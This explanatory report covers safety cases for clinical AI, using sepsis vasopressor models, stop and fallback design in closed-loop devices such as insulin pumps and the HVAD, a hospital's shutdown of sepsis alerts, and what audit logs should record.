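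The redesign, which belongs to stage 4, dealt with both problems. The team gave the model an extra piece of information, the change in dose relative to the previous step. They also added a term to the cost function:

*extra cost = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)*

If the dose changes by 0.75 or less, the penalty term is zero. Above that, the penalty grows with the size of the change. The developers set λ to control how much the penalty counts relative to everything else the model is learning.

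After retraining, the model recommended sudden changes in 170 of the 2,160 cases (8%). That is 77.5% fewer than before, a clear success for the method, but still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met, but "close" doesn't specify a limit. If they had set one beforehand at, say, 4%, the model would have failed.

A smaller weakness of the test is that the team used the same 2,160 patients to find the fault and to check the repair. At stage 5, Paterson and colleagues want verification data that played no part in development and that include difficult cases chosen on purpose. A new set of patients, many with widely swinging blood pressure, would have been more convincing.

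Neither sepsis team reached stage 6. At this stage, developers list what they have assumed about the hospital's equipment and patients, test the model inside the real system, and watch for signs that an assumption has failed. They also need a plan for responding if one does, such as switching to another component or mode of operation. NHS Digital likewise wants fail-safes ready in case a model's performance declines, and wants monitoring duties clearly divided between manufacturer and hospital.

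### The shape of the safety case

Jia and colleagues drew their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram in which boxes hold claims, circles hold evidence, and a diamond marks a claim that still needs support. In outline, it looks like this:

- The risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment is controlled.
  - The risk from fluids is controlled. (Still to be developed.)
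  - The risk from vasopressors is controlled.
    - The other vasopressor hazards are controlled. (Still to be developed.)
    - The risk of a sudden dose change is controlled by six diverse and effective barriers: clinicians and their training, the infusion pump, the choice of patient data, the design of the model, its evaluation, and explanations of its output.

The top claim uses the word "controlled" because no hospital can remove all the risk from treating sepsis. The part of the diagram that covers the model's design links each requirement to its evidence. The requirement about the cost function, for example, leads to the new penalty term, so a reader can trace the argument from the danger to the patient down to that term.

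The diagram also makes the gaps easy to see. The team made a detailed safety argument for one of its six vasopressor hazards and for none of the fluid hazards. It gave new evidence for the four barriers that concern the model, but did not test the clinician and the pump, the two existing barriers that would catch a bad recommendation after the model has made it. The evidence on explanations is also thin. It shows that the model relies on sensible measurements, above all a standard score of organ failure, but not that doctors make better decisions when they know this.

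### Four dangerous choices

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to a different model, the AI Clinician, which some of them had helped create. They looked at four hazards instead of one. They asked expert clinicians to define choices that looked dangerous whatever the right dose was, because there was no agreed standard of good treatment.

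In three of the scenarios, a patient with low blood pressure gets too little treatment, or one with high pressure gets too much drug. In the fourth, a patient who already has too much fluid gets more. The pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Arterial pressure is the average in the arteries. Venous pressure is measured in the large veins near the heart and is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

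| | Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | Times the condition arose | Times clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Arterial pressure 55 or below, venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
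| D | Arterial pressure 75 or above, venous pressure 15 or above, over 10 litres of fluid already retained | Highest fluid dose (over 240 ml an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The original AI Clinician made fewer of these choices than the human clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, the difference could have been due to chance.

The team then changed the reward by subtracting 30 points whenever a clinician in the training records had made one of the four unsafe choices. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was enough to alter the policy. Over 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made an unsafe choice 21,489 times (2.2%), the original AI 20,079 times (2.0%) and the retrained AI 18,929 times (1.9%).

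Festor and colleagues stress that the retrained AI made 12% fewer unsafe choices than clinicians, though more than half of that gain existed before retraining. The penalty removed 1,150 of the AI's unsafe recommendations, or about 6%. The remaining 18,929 amount to one in 52 of its decisions, or roughly one in eight of the situations in which a hazardous choice was possible. These counts come from the model's training data, so results might differ for new patients.

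Many unsafe recommendations remain because the penalty does not forbid them. The program will still recommend a choice if it estimates that better survival will earn more than 30 extra points. A hospital could add a separate check, like the dose limits in an infusion pump. All four scenarios are simple combinations of thresholds, so ordinary software could recognise them and withhold the recommendation. Doctors would still need a way to order the treatment for exceptional patients. After certain brain haemorrhages, for example, they may deliberately raise blood pressure to abnormal levels.

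### Did safety cost performance?

A policy's value is the total reward expected from following it. The retrained policy had an estimated value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and about zero for the clinicians' policy. At first sight, the safer, retrained policy seems slightly worse than the original at keeping patients alive.

The two scores cannot show whether the retrained AI would save fewer patients, because they use different rules. The retrained AI loses points for unsafe choices and the original did not, so the retrained AI's score would probably be lower even if just as many patients survived. To find out, researchers would have to score both policies with the original reward. Festor and colleagues may well be right to conclude that the constraints did not substantially impair the policy, but these figures cannot establish it.

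We also cannot tell from the figures how many patients would live. The team estimated the values from records of patients whose doctors had used their own judgement. Where the AI would have chosen a different treatment, nobody knows what would have happened. For much the same reason, the team did not assess the outcomes of the choices it labelled safe and unsafe.

The labels raise another difficulty. Clinicians left low blood pressure largely untreated in more than half of the cases in scenario A, which seems too often to be carelessness. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians tended to do this with patients who were less ill in other ways. They may have judged that these patients could tolerate low blood pressure. The data probably also still included some patients near the end of life, despite the team's efforts to exclude them, and their clinicians may have chosen not to treat them.

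If many of the clinicians' "unsafe" choices were reasonable, an AI that makes fewer of them is not necessarily safer. The experts who wrote the rules behind this comparison had no firm cut-offs to work from. Festor and colleagues partly allowed for this by repeating the comparison over a range of blood pressure thresholds. The rules also leave out many hazards, and they give the example of rapid fluids for patients with heart failure or fluid on the lungs.

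Even so, written rules are better than unwritten ones. An intensive care doctor who thinks 55 is the wrong threshold can say so, and the team can redo the calculations.

### Three claims still to prove

Both teams studied what the model recommends, but neither tested whether people can stop, audit or override the system. The doctor has the final say in Jia and colleagues' workflow, which shows only that an override is possible.

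A fuller safety case would add three sub-claims. The wording below is for a sepsis system that advises a doctor. Other developers could adapt it by changing the drugs, the staff and the safe state (the condition the patient is left in when the system stops).

| Property | Sub-claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stoppable | Staff can switch off the recommendations at any time. Infusions then continue at the last dose a doctor ordered, and a named doctor takes over the next decision. | In a simulated ward, cut off the system without warning, including halfway through a dose change. Time how long staff take to notice and take over, and check that no infusion stops or changes by itself. |
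| Auditable | From the records alone, an outsider can establish what data the model received, which version ran, what it recommended, what the doctor first intended and finally ordered, and what the nurse gave. | Plant errors in test cases, such as another patient's blood results or a wrong unit. Give an independent reviewer only the records and see how many of the errors the reviewer can trace. |
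| Overridable | Doctors reject hazardous recommendations before the drug reaches the patient, often enough to keep the risk acceptable. | Mix hazardous recommendations with sound ones in simulated cases. Count how often doctors follow the hazardous ones, and compare the result with a pass mark fixed in advance. |

The safe state needs particular care with vasopressors because they wear off within minutes. A stop button that also halted the pump could cause the drop in blood pressure that the safety case is meant to prevent, so stopping the advice and stopping the infusion must be separate actions. Continuing at the last dose is only a temporary answer because the patient's condition will change, which is why the sub-claim also names a doctor.

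Jia and colleagues' workflow would help with the other two tests. If the hospital records the doctor's first choice, the AI's recommendation and the final order, an auditor can see who changed what, and how often doctors switched from a safe dose to a dangerous one after seeing the AI's advice. Researchers have since used a simulation to test how doctors respond to unsafe sepsis advice.

The pass mark for overriding should depend on how often the model errs. The retrained AI Clinician made a hazardous recommendation in about 19 of every 1,000 decisions. If doctors caught 90% of these, about two per 1,000 decisions would still get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does, which is a matter for the hazard analysis.

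### Widening the case to the whole hospital

These sub-claims concern staff, pumps and records as well as the model, so they do not fit easily into AMLAS. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger, three-level structure that has room for them. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded".

The top level is an ethical argument about whether the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's freedom to decide fall fairly on those affected. The middle level concerns the safety of the whole system, within the conditions its designers intended and outside them. The bottom level concerns the model. AMLAS supplies this argument for a model with one purpose, such as recommending vasopressors, but developers of general-purpose models need a different one.

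The claim that the system can be stopped belongs mostly in the middle level. Habli and colleagues describe designs in which a monitor checks an AI component's performance and switches to a simpler alternative if it falls too low, but they point out that software often cannot determine at the time whether an AI's answer is right. In sepsis, a monitor could detect the four scenarios but not a dose that was wrong in some less obvious way.

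The claim that staff can override the system depends partly on the top level. Staff who are afraid to disagree with an AI system their hospital has bought are a weak safeguard, even if the screen clearly displays an "override" button.

Habli and colleagues also describe a hazard that no test of the model would reveal. Under intensive care rules, a nurse should have a written prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that would not proceed without an electronic prescription might delay urgent treatment, even if every dose it recommended was correct.

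BIG is a plan for arranging an argument, and so far it has been illustrated with separate examples from different fields. The BIG paper uses Jia and colleagues' work for the model level but does not present a complete case for a sepsis system. The paper says the field urgently needs worked cases on real systems.

### Confirmation bias and paper safety

A larger structure also means more documentation, and critics doubt that the documentation makes anyone safer. The best-known critic is the engineer Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook. According to *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, her *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) attracted attention for stating that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. That comparison proves little by itself, because offshore drilling is dangerous with or without safety cases,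 and it was a disaster that led to British operators having to write them.

Leveson's objection about confirmation bias is harder to answer. As *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises it, people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. Leveson also criticises "after-the-fact assurance", in which engineers try to justify a design once they have finished it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

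The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod aircraft, on which all 14 people on board died. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from *The Nimrod Review* says the safety case "missed the key dangers". Haddon-Cave, who led the review, later listed faults in the military system behind it, including prior assumptions of safety, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and documents that went unused. *The Nimrod Review* recommended the name "risk cases" instead, which would at least direct writers' attention to what could go wrong.

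The objection about timing does not fit the sepsis work, because Jia and colleagues analysed the hazards while the design could still change, found a serious fault and changed the model. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject this objection more generally, because it assumes that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They do accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

The sepsis papers show why, because in both cases the people who built or modified the model also judged whether it was safe. One team judged 8% close enough to 3%. The other concluded that making the model safer had reduced its performance only slightly, but based this on two scores that are not comparable. There is no sign of bad faith, and both papers publish the numbers that a critic needs, but a hospital that read only the conclusions would be too confident.

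Independent challenge is the most obvious remedy, but independence alone is not enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each case, and that a registry keep the approved versions for comparison. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and still missed the main dangers. Haddon-Cave also criticised audits that looked only at process. For a sepsis system, a useful challenger would have access to the model and the data, time to run new tests, and the authority to delay deployment.

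A second remedy is to write the doubts into the case. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim might be false. The authors record each defeater, and then either answer it with evidence or list it as unresolved. They can also write a "countercase", which argues that the system is unsafe. For the two sepsis systems, a list of defeaters might begin:

- A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 does not count as a sudden change.
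- The developers found the fault and checked the repair on the same patients.
- The counts of unsafe choices come from training data.
- Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" choices may have been correct.
- Nobody has shown that doctors catch the hazardous recommendations that remain.

Each of these doubts would take a few lines to record. The first three need only further analysis of patient records, but the last needs an experiment with doctors. A regulator could learn more from this list than from another hundred pages of supporting evidence, provided whoever wrote it looked for serious doubts and not just ones they could easily answer.

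The third remedy is to keep revising the case after deployment. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had used AMLAS. Once the system was in use, a hazard emerged that the original analysis had not included. The software could correctly report cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the developers went back to the hazard analysis. Revision is harder when a hospital's software relies on a model from another company. Lee and colleagues warn that such models can change without notice, so the hospital may be relying on a safety case for a version it no longer runs.

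## Stopping the system and leaving the patient safe

Software that only gives advice is usually simple to stop, because clinicians can carry on without it. A device that adjusts a drug by itself is harder to stop safely, because the patient may depend on the next dose. Its designers have to choose a safe state for the patient and show that staff can take over from there.

### Four kinds of stop

A stop can affect a single dose or every hospital that uses a product. A safety case should deal with each kind of stop separately, because different people make the decision and different arrangements have to replace the system.

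| Stop | Who may trigger it | Typical trigger | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | The software, or the clinician who receives the output | A dose above a fixed limit; missing or impossible data | The existing order stands, and a clinician decides this case |
| Suspend the system at one bedside | The device, a nurse or doctor, or a patient at home | A lost sensor; a patient who does not respond as expected | A fallback dose at first, then manual care |
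| Switch it off across a hospital | A named committee, with someone on call at all hours | A flood of false alarms; a new disease; a change in the records software | The care the hospital gave before, with enough staff to give it |
| Withdraw or roll back a version everywhere | The manufacturer, sometimes at a regulator's request | A fault in the version itself; reports of harm from several sites | The previous version, another product or manual care |

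European law requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk AI, but one button cannot serve all four purposes. A nurse who sees something wrong at a bedside should be able to suspend the system there without anyone's permission. Switching it off across a hospital also takes it away from patients it is helping, so that decision needs wider agreement. But a monthly committee cannot act in an emergency, so someone with the authority to stop the system has to be on call.

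Rolling a model back to an earlier version works only if that version still suits the hospital. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) warns that even a routine update to a hospital's records software can change the definitions of a model's inputs. A version from before the update could then misread new data.

### When off is the dangerous state

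A physiologic closed-loop device measures something in the patient's body, calculates a dose, delivers it and measures again. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists examples including ventilators that adjust oxygen, pumps that adjust blood-pressure drugs and systems that deliver insulin.

Some devices are safe when switched off. *Auricular vagus nerve stimulator for closed-loop biofeedback-based operation* describes a device that stimulates a nerve through the ear. If the voltage or current goes out of bounds, a circuit immediately cuts the stimulation power without involving the device's microcontroller, so the shutdown works even if the software has crashed. The patient loses only some stimulation. A pump that gives opioid painkillers is similar in one respect, because it should stop if the patient shows signs of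 an overdose.

A patient on vasopressors, by contrast, can lose blood pressure within minutes of a stop. The most serious recent example of harm from a stop involves the HVAD, an implanted pump with no AI that helps a failing heart circulate blood. Some of these pumps restarted late or not at all after a stop, such as when someone exchanged the external controller. FDA's *Stop New Implants of the Medtronic HVAD System* (2021) reports that by June 2021 this fault had led to more than 100 complaints, 14 deaths and 13 pump removals.

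The fault did not make a running pump stop, so the safest course was to keep it running. Medtronic's *HVAD serial number lookup tool* carries the warning that it is "critical to avoid pump stops". The risk varied between manufacturing lots. Medtronic (2022) put the two-year chance that a pump would stop and then restart late or fail to restart at 21.8% in one group and 2.1% in another.

Medtronic stopped selling the HVAD in June 2021, partly because of this fault and partly because patients had more neurological problems and deaths than those with rival pumps. This protected future patients, but about 2,000 people in the United States still had a pump that nobody could safely switch off. FDA advised against removing pumps that worked properly, since the operation would generally be riskier than leaving them in. Medtronic later supplied a backup controller with modified software. From 2023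 it recommended that patients with higher-risk pumps call their hospital coordinator before exchanging a controller, according to FDA's *Recalls Related to the HVAD System*.

### Fallback, alarms and handover

The FDA defines a fallback mode as the mode a closed-loop device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. In one of its examples, a sensor comes loose from a patient receiving a drug. The device warns the user and continues the drug at a predetermined rate.

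The user then has to take over and needs to know more than the current dose. FDA recommends that the screen show how much drug the device has given, how the patient's vital signs have changed, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise it could add its own dose to one it has no record of.

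A controller that works well can also hide a patient's decline. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally. The controller raises the vasopressor dose, blood pressure stays normal, and the pressure alarm never sounds. When the device reaches its maximum dose, or someone switches it off, staff discover that the patient is far sicker than they thought. FDA therefore wants a device to display current and past doses, and to warn users when it approaches its limits, for example when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected.

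Manufacturers should also test whether people can do what the fallback requires of them. FDA advises them to consider how quickly users react, whether they can reach the controls, and what training they need. If the instructions tell a user to recognise a danger and intervene, the manufacturer should submit test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. Testing in a simulated ward may not be enough, because some mistakes caused by relying on automation appear only in real use.

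Much of this advice refers to IEC 60601-1-10, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. FDA recommends its clauses on fallback modes, alarms, usability and data logs, among others. The standard also covers controllers that adapt or use neural networks, according to IEC (2007). FDA cites the 2020 version, and ISO's *IEC/AWI 60601-1-10* lists a second edition that is still in draft. The FDA guidance, which is not binding, is less helpful on AI. FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they trained and tested a machine-learning controller, but leaves specific recommendations to individual discussions with them.

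Automated insulin dosing has stricter rules. In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to sell such software as a moderate-risk device must meet "special controls", which are binding conditions for that type of device. FDA first set them in 2019 for Control-IQ, a product of the American company Tandem Diabetes Care. Under FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), a manufacturer must:

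- show that treatment stays safe when the software loses contact with the glucose sensor or the pump, and when contact returns;
- test that the system correctly handles and logs critical events during the interruption, such as a blocked pump;
- ensure that the software keeps working safely if it receives data outside the expected range;
- carry out a study showing that intended users can operate the device safely.

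The rule sets no time limit for entering a fallback mode. Manufacturers propose their own, and FDA judges whether the measures are appropriate. The Omnipod 5, an insulin system for people with type 1 diabetes, normally recalculates the dose every five minutes. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it gives no more than the basal dose, the background insulin programmed by the user. It returns to full automatic control when it receives a valid reading. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Omnipod 5 software also describes a manual mode, in which the pump follows a programme set by the user or a clinician.

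This is a sensible safe state because too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness, while somewhat too little usually raises blood sugar only over hours. The system therefore limits the dose without stopping it.

### A faulty speaker that stopped insulin

In July 2025 Tandem Diabetes Care warned users that some of its t:slim X2 insulin pumps had speakers with faulty wiring. The pump's software checks the speaker by measuring the current through it. If the current is outside the expected range, the pump declares a malfunction, stops delivering insulin and no longer works. Its *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025) reports 700 adverse events, including 59 injuries, and no deaths.

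The check makes some sense because a pump with a broken speaker may be unable to warn its user about other faults, but stopping all insulin is a drastic response. The stop also disconnects the pump from the glucose sensor and Tandem's phone app, so the user can lose both insulin and the readings that would reveal the problem. A safety case could have compared this design with a gentler fallback, such as continuing the basal dose and vibrating until the user responds.

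The FDA put the recall in its most serious category. Even so, its *Insulin Pump Correction* advises people to keep using an affected pump until the malfunction occurs and to have another way of taking insulin ready. Tandem promised a software update that would detect speaker failures earlier and add persistent vibration alerts.

Restarting can be dangerous too. In another 2025 recall, Tandem's dosing software misread glucose trends around a gap in the sensor data. This happened when glucose was above 255 milligrams per decilitre at the start or end of the gap, and the FDA warned that the software could then deliver too much or too little insulin. A test that ended once the system had stopped safely would not have revealed this fault.

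### The timing condition

A stop protects the patient only if manual care is in place before the harm occurs:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to switch + time to restore manual care < time to harm*

Timing starts when the fault begins, which may be well before an alarm sounds. Detection includes the time a nurse takes to reach the bed. Restoring manual care can be the slowest step, because someone may have to find a pump, prepare a drug and choose a dose.

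Suppose a device controls an intensive care patient's vasopressor, and a software fault stops the infusion. This table gives illustrative times in seconds. The last column shows the same night shift with a pump that continues at the last safe dose when the software fails.

| | Day shift | Night shift | Night shift, pump continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 90 | 210 | 210 |
| Decide | 45 | 45 | 45 |
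| Switch | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Restore manual care | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 270 | 390 | 390 |
| Time to harm | 300 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Margin | 30 | −90 | 810 |

By day, the team has 30 seconds to spare. At night the nurse takes two minutes longer to arrive, so the stop fails by a minute and a half. The hospital could employ more night staff, but a pump that keeps running after the system stops would help much more, because it gives the nurse 15 extra minutes.

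Average times would be misleading, because if the day shift averaged 270 seconds, many stops would take longer and some would take more than 300. A hospital should use the slow responses from its drills and the time to harm for the most fragile patients it expects to treat.

When an insulin pump stops, harm usually takes hours, but the condition may still not be met. If the pump stops at night and its speaker is broken, the user may not notice until morning. Tandem's planned vibration alerts would shorten the time to detect, which the speaker fault lengthens.

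### How many successful tests are enough

A stop that works in ten drills may still fail in the eleventh. Under the statistical "rule of three", *n* tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from the chance of *n* successful stops in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each stop fails with probability *p*. A failure rate becomes implausible at the 95% level once that chance falls below 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* this happens when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. A manufacturer therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to claim that a stop fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. Lijo's figure of 352 checks for an error rate of 0.85% comes from the same calculation.

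One failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about one in 630. The manufacturer would then need about 4,750 tests in all, with no further failures, to bring the limit back to one in 1,000.

A small trial without serious adverse events cannot rule them out, as the Omnipod 5 trials show. In a preliminary study, 36 people used the system for two weeks, and none had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin. By the rule of three, the true rate of either event could still have been as high as 8% over two weeks. In the main study, 240 people used the system for 13 weeks, and FDA reports three cases of severe low blood sugar and one of ketoacidosis. The investigators did not attribute the low blood sugar to the system, and they suspected that the ketoacidosis came from a failure at the site where insulin entered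 the body.

The rule also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Unplugging the same cable 3,000 times is little evidence of how the system will handle a frozen screen or a failed network. Engineers can run many varied tests by connecting the real device to a computer model of a patient, which FDA calls hardware-in-the-loop testing. They can then vary the fault, the patient and the moment of failure.

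No hospital can run 3,000 drills with its nurses. If it runs 30 and all succeed, the failure rate for the human part of the stop could still be about 10%. When a stop needs both a switch and a nurse, thousands of successful switch tests don't reduce that uncertainty. The safety case is stronger for a device whose fallback gives people plenty of time to respond, because a slow response then does less harm. The count of successful tests may also have to start again with a new version of the software or a new group of staff.

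### Michigan switches off its sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off alerts from an AI system, the Epic sepsis model, after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient between three and four weeks earlier.

Finlayson and colleagues report that the hospital's clinical AI committee, which one of them chairs, made the decision. They blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. Many COVID-19 patients had fevers without bacterial sepsis, so the relationship between the two differed from that in the training data.

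Later figures support the nurses' complaint. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts the model would have produced at a standard threshold in four health systems, including Michigan's. In the week of the first COVID-19 case, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day. Over the next three weeks the share rose to 11%, 15% and 21%. Compared with three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts.

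Wong and colleagues did not test accuracy, so these figures do not show that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time. The explanation in the earlier letter is plausible but unproven. The committee had enough reason to stop the model without proving it, because nurses were getting more alerts than they could handle.

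Switching the model off was probably fairly safe, because staff could still look for sepsis themselves and the model had missed two-thirds of cases at the same hospital in the year before the pandemic. Neither paper reports how patients with sepsis fared afterwards, so it is unknown whether switching it off helped them.

The case also shows how slow a hospital-wide stop can be when it depends on complaints. A delay of a few weeks may be tolerable for a warning system, but not for one that sets doses. Wong and colleagues argue that hospitals using AI must be able to assess and disable alerts quickly. Finlayson and colleagues suggest automated monitoring for sudden changes, an easy way for clinicians to report concerns, and confirmation that someone has read their report.

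### Designs that interrupt AI while it runs

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes building these stops into the software that connects AI to patient care. A layer in that software would check every use of an AI tool before the output could affect a patient. Each tool would have a record of its purpose, permitted patients, version and known failures, and the layer would block any use outside those limits.

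Their example is care for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, with nine AI tools for tasks from reading scans to planning surgery. If a scanner's settings fall outside the range in which developers validated a tool, the layer blocks that tool. If the software's estimate of a bone's outline is too uncertain, the layer restricts surgical planning. Every control must have a defined trigger, a response, a responsible person and a log entry.

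The same layer can also restrict or suspend an entire tool until someone has tested it again. It could do so after repeated overrides by clinicians, falling accuracy, worse results in one group of patients or a safety incident. Hospitals would also need a plan for returning to an earlier version and rules for retiring a tool. If the tools act as part of an AI agent, which plans its own steps, the agent's permission to act remains limited and can be revoked.

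Xu and colleagues propose a design but present no results from a hospital. They accept that the layer cannot make an unvalidated model safe. Like any automatic monitor, it could miss a wrong answer that looks plausible. Frequent needless stops would also burden staff, who might look for ways around them.

Xu and colleagues suggest running the layer silently at first, so that it records what it would have blocked without affecting care. A hospital could then count the needless stops before letting the layer block anything. It would still need drills, because silent running would not show whether staff can take over.

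A networked device may also fail to receive the command to stop. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a design in which a central supervisor sends each device several commands in advance. If the connection fails, the device works through the remaining commands and then enters a fail-safe mode. It can therefore stop without a new message, but someone must still choose a fail-safe mode that suits the patient.

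### What weakens a stop

Staff may forget how to do the work themselves. FDA calls this skill degradation and lists it among the hazards of automation. A nurse who has not adjusted a vasopressor by hand for a year will probably take longer to decide on a dose and may choose a worse one. FDA suggests simulations in which trainees experience automation failures and missing alarms. A hospital could also schedule regular periods of manual care, though patients would lose any benefit of the automation during those periods.

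A hospital can also come to depend on the system in ways that a test at one bedside does not reveal. Suppose that under manual control each patient's vasopressor needs five minutes of a nurse's attention every 15 minutes, and that each nurse looks after two such patients, which takes ten minutes out of every 15. After automating the work, the hospital gives each nurse four patients. A nurse can cope if one device stops, but if every device stops at once, each nurse has 20 minutes of work to do every 15 minutes. The hospital therefore has to plan staffing for a full shutdown separately from staffing for a single failure. Managers who know they lack the staff may also hesitate to order a full shutdown.

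Other software can also depend on the system. In the osteoporosis design, a tool that estimates fracture risk supplies information to one that suggests treatment, so suspending the first leaves the second without an input it needs. Xu and colleagues want hospitals to map these dependencies before they change a tool, and to limit how long each output remains valid.

Stopping the system does not undo what it has already done. Insulin under the skin keeps working after the pump stops, which is why FDA suggests that limits on dosing take account of drugs the body has not yet responded to. The effects of advice can last much longer. If a faulty version has read scans for ten days and missed some fractures, a rollback corrects later readings, but some patients have already gone home untreated. The hospital has to recheck the scans that version read and call back anyone who needs care, so it needs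 records of which version read each scan.

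## Auditing the system: what must be recorded and who can check it

A hospital that rolls back a faulty version can search its logs for the scans that version read. An investigator needs more detail to find out why one patient came to harm, because the fault may lie in the data, the model, the screen or the clinician's decision, and each would need a different repair.

### Six questions about one case

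An audit has to answer six questions about each case. If the log lacks an answer, an investigator can sometimes recover it from elsewhere.

| Question | What to log | If the log lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system receive? | Patient identifier; the exact data or image, with times; missing values; any limit on what the system searched | The investigator can look up the original data, unless someone has since corrected them. |
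| Which version ran? | Versions of the model and the software around it; instructions to the model; alert threshold and other settings | The manufacturer may have a dated release history. |
| What did it produce? | The full output, with scores, intermediate steps and failed attempts | The investigator can run the same version again, if it always gives the same answer. |
| What did the clinician see? | The text or mark on the screen; who opened it and when | Usually nobody can recover this. |
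| What did the clinician do? | The final decision, its time and author; any reason for rejecting the output | Orders and notes show the decision but seldom the reason. |
| What happened to the patient? | Later diagnoses, test results and harm, with dates | The patient's record may show it, if the patient comes back to the same hospital. |

A system's version includes more than its model. For the many newer tools that use a large language model, it also includes the prompt, which is the set of instructions the model responds to when it writes text. The developers of a German chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease revised its standing prompt after early user feedback, so *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* excludes conversations from the launch day.

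Settings can also change what a system receives. Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, uses language models to answer clinicians' questions about a patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's whole history and replaced it with a two-year window. An answer in August might therefore omit an operation from 2019 that an answer in May had mentioned. Unless the log includes the search window, the omission looks like a mistake by the model.

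Recording a system's intermediate steps helps investigators locate a fault. Hyperscribe, a product of the American company Canvas Medical, turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's chart. In one case it attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The final note alone would not show whether the speech recognition or a later step had confused the speakers. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) traced the error to a prompt with vague directions for telling speakers apart. The log should also include failed attempts. In the paper's experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note ran into at least one error, and automatic retries fixed most of these before anyone could notice.

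Auditors normally treat the patient's notes as independent evidence of what happened, which is harder to do when a tool like Hyperscribe drafts them. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* points out that other staff use AI-written notes and that omissions in them are hard to spot. The log should therefore preserve the AI's draft alongside the clinician's final text. For systems that also prepare orders, *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu, 2026) argues that a clinician must explicitly authorise each order for the specific patient before it is released. The log then needs to record who authorised each order and when.

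### A missed lung cancer

Suppose a woman has a chest X-ray for a persistent cough. The hospital uses an AI tool that marks possible tumours for the radiologist. The radiologist reports a normal X-ray, but seven months later a scan shows lung cancer, and the first X-ray turns out to show a small nodule in the same place. This is what a complete log might contain:

| Question | Log entry |
|---|---|
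| Received | The correct X-ray, taken at 14:01 |
| Version | 3.2, with an alert threshold of 0.70 |
| Produced | A nodule in the left lung, score 0.74; result ready at 14:05 |
| Seen | Radiologist opened the X-ray at 14:03; no mark on the screen |
| Done | Radiologist signed "no suspicious lesion" at 14:07 |
| Patient | Lung cancer in the same place, seven months later |

The AI found the nodule, but its result arrived two minutes after the radiologist had opened the image. The viewing software loads marks only when someone opens an image, so the radiologist never saw the AI's mark. The hospital can fix the viewer, search the log for other X-rays that were opened before the AI's result arrived, and ask a radiologist to read them again.

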